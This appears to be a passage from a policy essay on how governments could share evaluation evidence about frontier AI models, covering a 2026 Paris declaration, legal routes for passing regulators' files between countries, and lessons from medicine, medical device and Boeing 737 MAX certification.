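In November 2026, some governments and developers endorsed a few of these ideas at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The list of signatories has since changed. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) named six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four research and civil society groups. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), published the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. It lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no longer includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

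In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration, though the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The EU itself is not listed as a signatory, so the declaration does not commit the AI Office, which holds the model reports.

The signatories promise to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and set up a public collection, which might hold testing methods and results. If they do, a scientist in Nairobi could compare tests of several models without asking anyone's permission. International panels could also use the results, since nothing in the collection would be secret.

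Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", as far as this fits "existing practices and arrangements". Under that wording, a company that already admits evaluators would have to change little, and a company that doesn't can decide that outside testing would be inappropriate. The promise to build ways of shutting models down is firmer, and covers training and internal use.

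The signatories also commit to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, but in looser terms. They "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents, including between governments, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text sets no deadlines or penalties and does not mention confidential files. CeSIA, a French safety group, told reporters that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

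The signatories commit to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Canada could therefore later recognise the EU's standards instead of writing its own, and the companies' commitment would cover them. A government would still need a law to enforce that commitment.

### From a regulator's file to an international panel

Suppose the AI Office has the full April results. Officials in Canada, the experts who write the *International AI Safety Report* and the members of the UN's scientific panel all want to read them. Some of the evidence might reach them in four lawful ways.

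| Route | Who must agree | What the recipient learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's consent | The developer | Whatever the developer allows | Developers with bad results have most reason to refuse |
| Legal gateway | Lawmakers, then both regulators | Possibly the whole file | Often open only to regulators |
| Redacted summary | The regulator, usually after hearing the developer | The conclusions and some figures | Readers can't check the reasoning |
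| Testing on the regulator's premises | The regulator | Answers to the recipient's own questions | The host needs staff and decides what leaves the building |

Sharing evidence with the manufacturer's consent already works for medicines in poorer countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses drugs for diseases such as HIV and malaria. If the manufacturer agrees, the WHO sends its assessment and inspection reports in confidence to national regulators, which aim to decide within 90 days. Manufacturers usually have good reason to agree, because a single assessment can get them into many small markets quickly.

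A small country could use the same idea for AI by making consent a condition of market access. Brazil, for example, could let Heron's developer sell there if the developer authorised the AI Office to send Brazil a copy of the model report. The developer would have almost nothing to prepare. It could instead send the report directly, but Brazil would then want the AI Office to confirm that this copy matched its own. Brazil might use the same form to request consent to show a panel the test results. A developer that refused would lose Brazilian sales, so consent would no longer be purely voluntary.

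**Legal gateways** let one regulator share a file with another even if the company objects. Article 78 of the AI Act provides one for foreign "regulatory authorities" that have signed an adequate secrecy agreement. That term may exclude the most useful recipients. The UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI and several other members of the testing network test models but have no power to regulate. The Commission could perhaps argue that a testing institute counts if it belongs to a ministry that does regulate. An international panel of scientists would have a much weaker claim.

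American drug law handles this better. The FDA's rules let it share confidential commercial information with foreign officials, a category that includes staff of international organisations that harmonise standards or coordinate public health work. Both the organisation and the individual must promise secrecy in writing. An AI law could copy this clause and name the UN panel. The panel currently has neither secure storage for the file nor a rule about members who work for a rival developer, and would then need both.

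The recipient's laws matter too. A Canadian court opened Health Canada's drug trial reports to researchers, so the Commission would want to be certain that a Canadian judge could not order the publication of Heron's safeguard data.

**A redacted summary** is the easiest route for an international panel, because the panel can cite it. The EMA has long published its own assessment of each drug it approves, alongside the company's reports. The AI Office could do the same for frontier models. A summary for Heron might state that novices planned one step of a dangerous experiment better with the model than with a search engine, and that the safeguards blocked most but not all requests. It could leave out which step it was and which requests got through.

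It matters who redacts the evidence. Anthropic decided what to remove from METR's October assessment, whereas a regulator would hear the developer's objections but make the final decision itself, as the EMA does. The regulator could also tell readers how strong the redacted evidence was, although they would have to trust its judgment.

**Testing on the regulator's premises** lets outsiders ask their own questions without taking the file away. British health researchers do something similar through OpenSAFELY, a system built in 2020 for studying patients' records. They write their analysis using dummy data. The system then runs it on the real records and staff check the results before releasing them, so the researchers never see an individual patient's record.

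An international panel could send the AI Office a question in the same way, such as whether novices gain more from models trained with more computing power. Officials would answer it from all the model reports they hold and release a chart without company names. No single developer could produce that chart, since none has its rivals' results. However, the developers' trials would have to be similar enough to combine, which is another reason for common technical requirements. With so few frontier developers, readers might also guess which company each point on the chart represents.

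The Commission can appoint outside experts to test a model directly, and it might choose someone from a foreign institute. But that expert would owe the Commission secrecy and could not share the results with the institute without a legal gateway or the developer's consent.

### Easy assessors and copied mistakes

Recognition can weaken the demand for evidence if companies choose who examines them, as the EU learned from medical devices. Private bodies certify these devices for a fee, and a certificate from any of them gives access to the whole EU market. In 2012, reporters from the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant with the same design faults as one that surgeons had stopped using. They found a Slovak body willing to certify it. The EU has since tightened its rules.

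An AI developer would have the same temptation if every country accepted a report from any licensed assessor. The receiving country can largely prevent this by naming the assessors it trusts. The FDA did so when it examined the European inspectorates one by one, and the UK accepts drug assessments from only seven regulators. Governments can also accept a foreign test result but decide for themselves whether it is good enough, which makes a lenient assessor less useful to a developer.

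Mistakes are harder to guard against, because regulators that trust each other can all repeat the same one. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, after letting Boeing's employees do much of the work. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful late in development without making this clear to all the officials concerned. Europe's aviation regulator relied heavily on the FAA's findings and approved the aircraft later in March 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

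When regulators rely on another country's review, they lose independent chances to catch a flaw. If each of five regulators has a one in five chance of missing a hidden flaw, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases if they work independently, but once in five if four of them adopt the first one's conclusion. Real reviews are never fully independent, since every regulator starts with the developer's own documents, but the difference is large enough to justify some duplicated work.

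After the second crash, other regulators stopped following the FAA's lead. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and the FAA did so two days later, after most of the world. The European regulator then carried out its own review and let the aircraft fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA did.

Passing on the file avoids much of this danger, because each regulator can still form its own view. Governments could also divide up the new experiments. If the AI Office gave Heron's model report to Britain, Canada and Japan, Britain could repeat the April trial with different novices while Canada attacked the safeguards and Japan looked for signs of deception. They would share the results, but each would make its own decision. Heron's developer would still have to support three sets of tests, but wouldn't have to repeat the same tests for each country.

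AI tests are immature, so governments have reason to be careful about what they harmonise first. If the members of the testing network had agreed in 2025 to use models to judge one another's safety, they would have adopted a method whose verdicts differed from people's about a quarter of the time. The ICH updated its 1996 guideline on clinical trials in 2016 and again in 2025. It can revise its rules slowly because human bodies don't change, whereas an AI test may be obsolete within a year.

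That argument applies mainly to compulsory tests and pass marks. A common format does little harm if the tests change, and old reports may become more useful as researchers learn which results predicted trouble. Governments could also agree now to keep complete test logs in a form that others can read.

### Recognition without Washington or Beijing

The ICH began with the three markets that mattered most, but neither of the two countries that matter most in AI is a reliable partner for sharing evidence. The United States belongs to the testing network and helped lead its first joint test, but it does not appear among the participants in the next two. CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, and its parent agency, NIST (2026), stated that it would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". Doubts about CAISI have since grown. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement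 raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports, which foreign regulators would need to see before they could rely on its assessments.

China has no institute in the network. The Chinese regulator collects a great deal of information from chatbot companies, but most of it concerns what a chatbot may tell the public, so other countries would gain little from receiving its files.

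The remaining members can still share what they obtain as buyers. Together, the EU, the UK, Japan, Canada and South Korea are a market that few developers would abandon, and most of them already have people who can test models. Their agreement would not help if the US government forbade Heron's developer to share the evidence. If Congress instead passed something like the FRONTIER Act, American officials would hold unredacted reports on the largest developers. A legal gateway in that act for sharing the reports with foreign assessors could help those assessors more than any agreement among buyers.

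The UK wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The United States and China are both members, and the G20 decides by consensus, so either could block an agreement.
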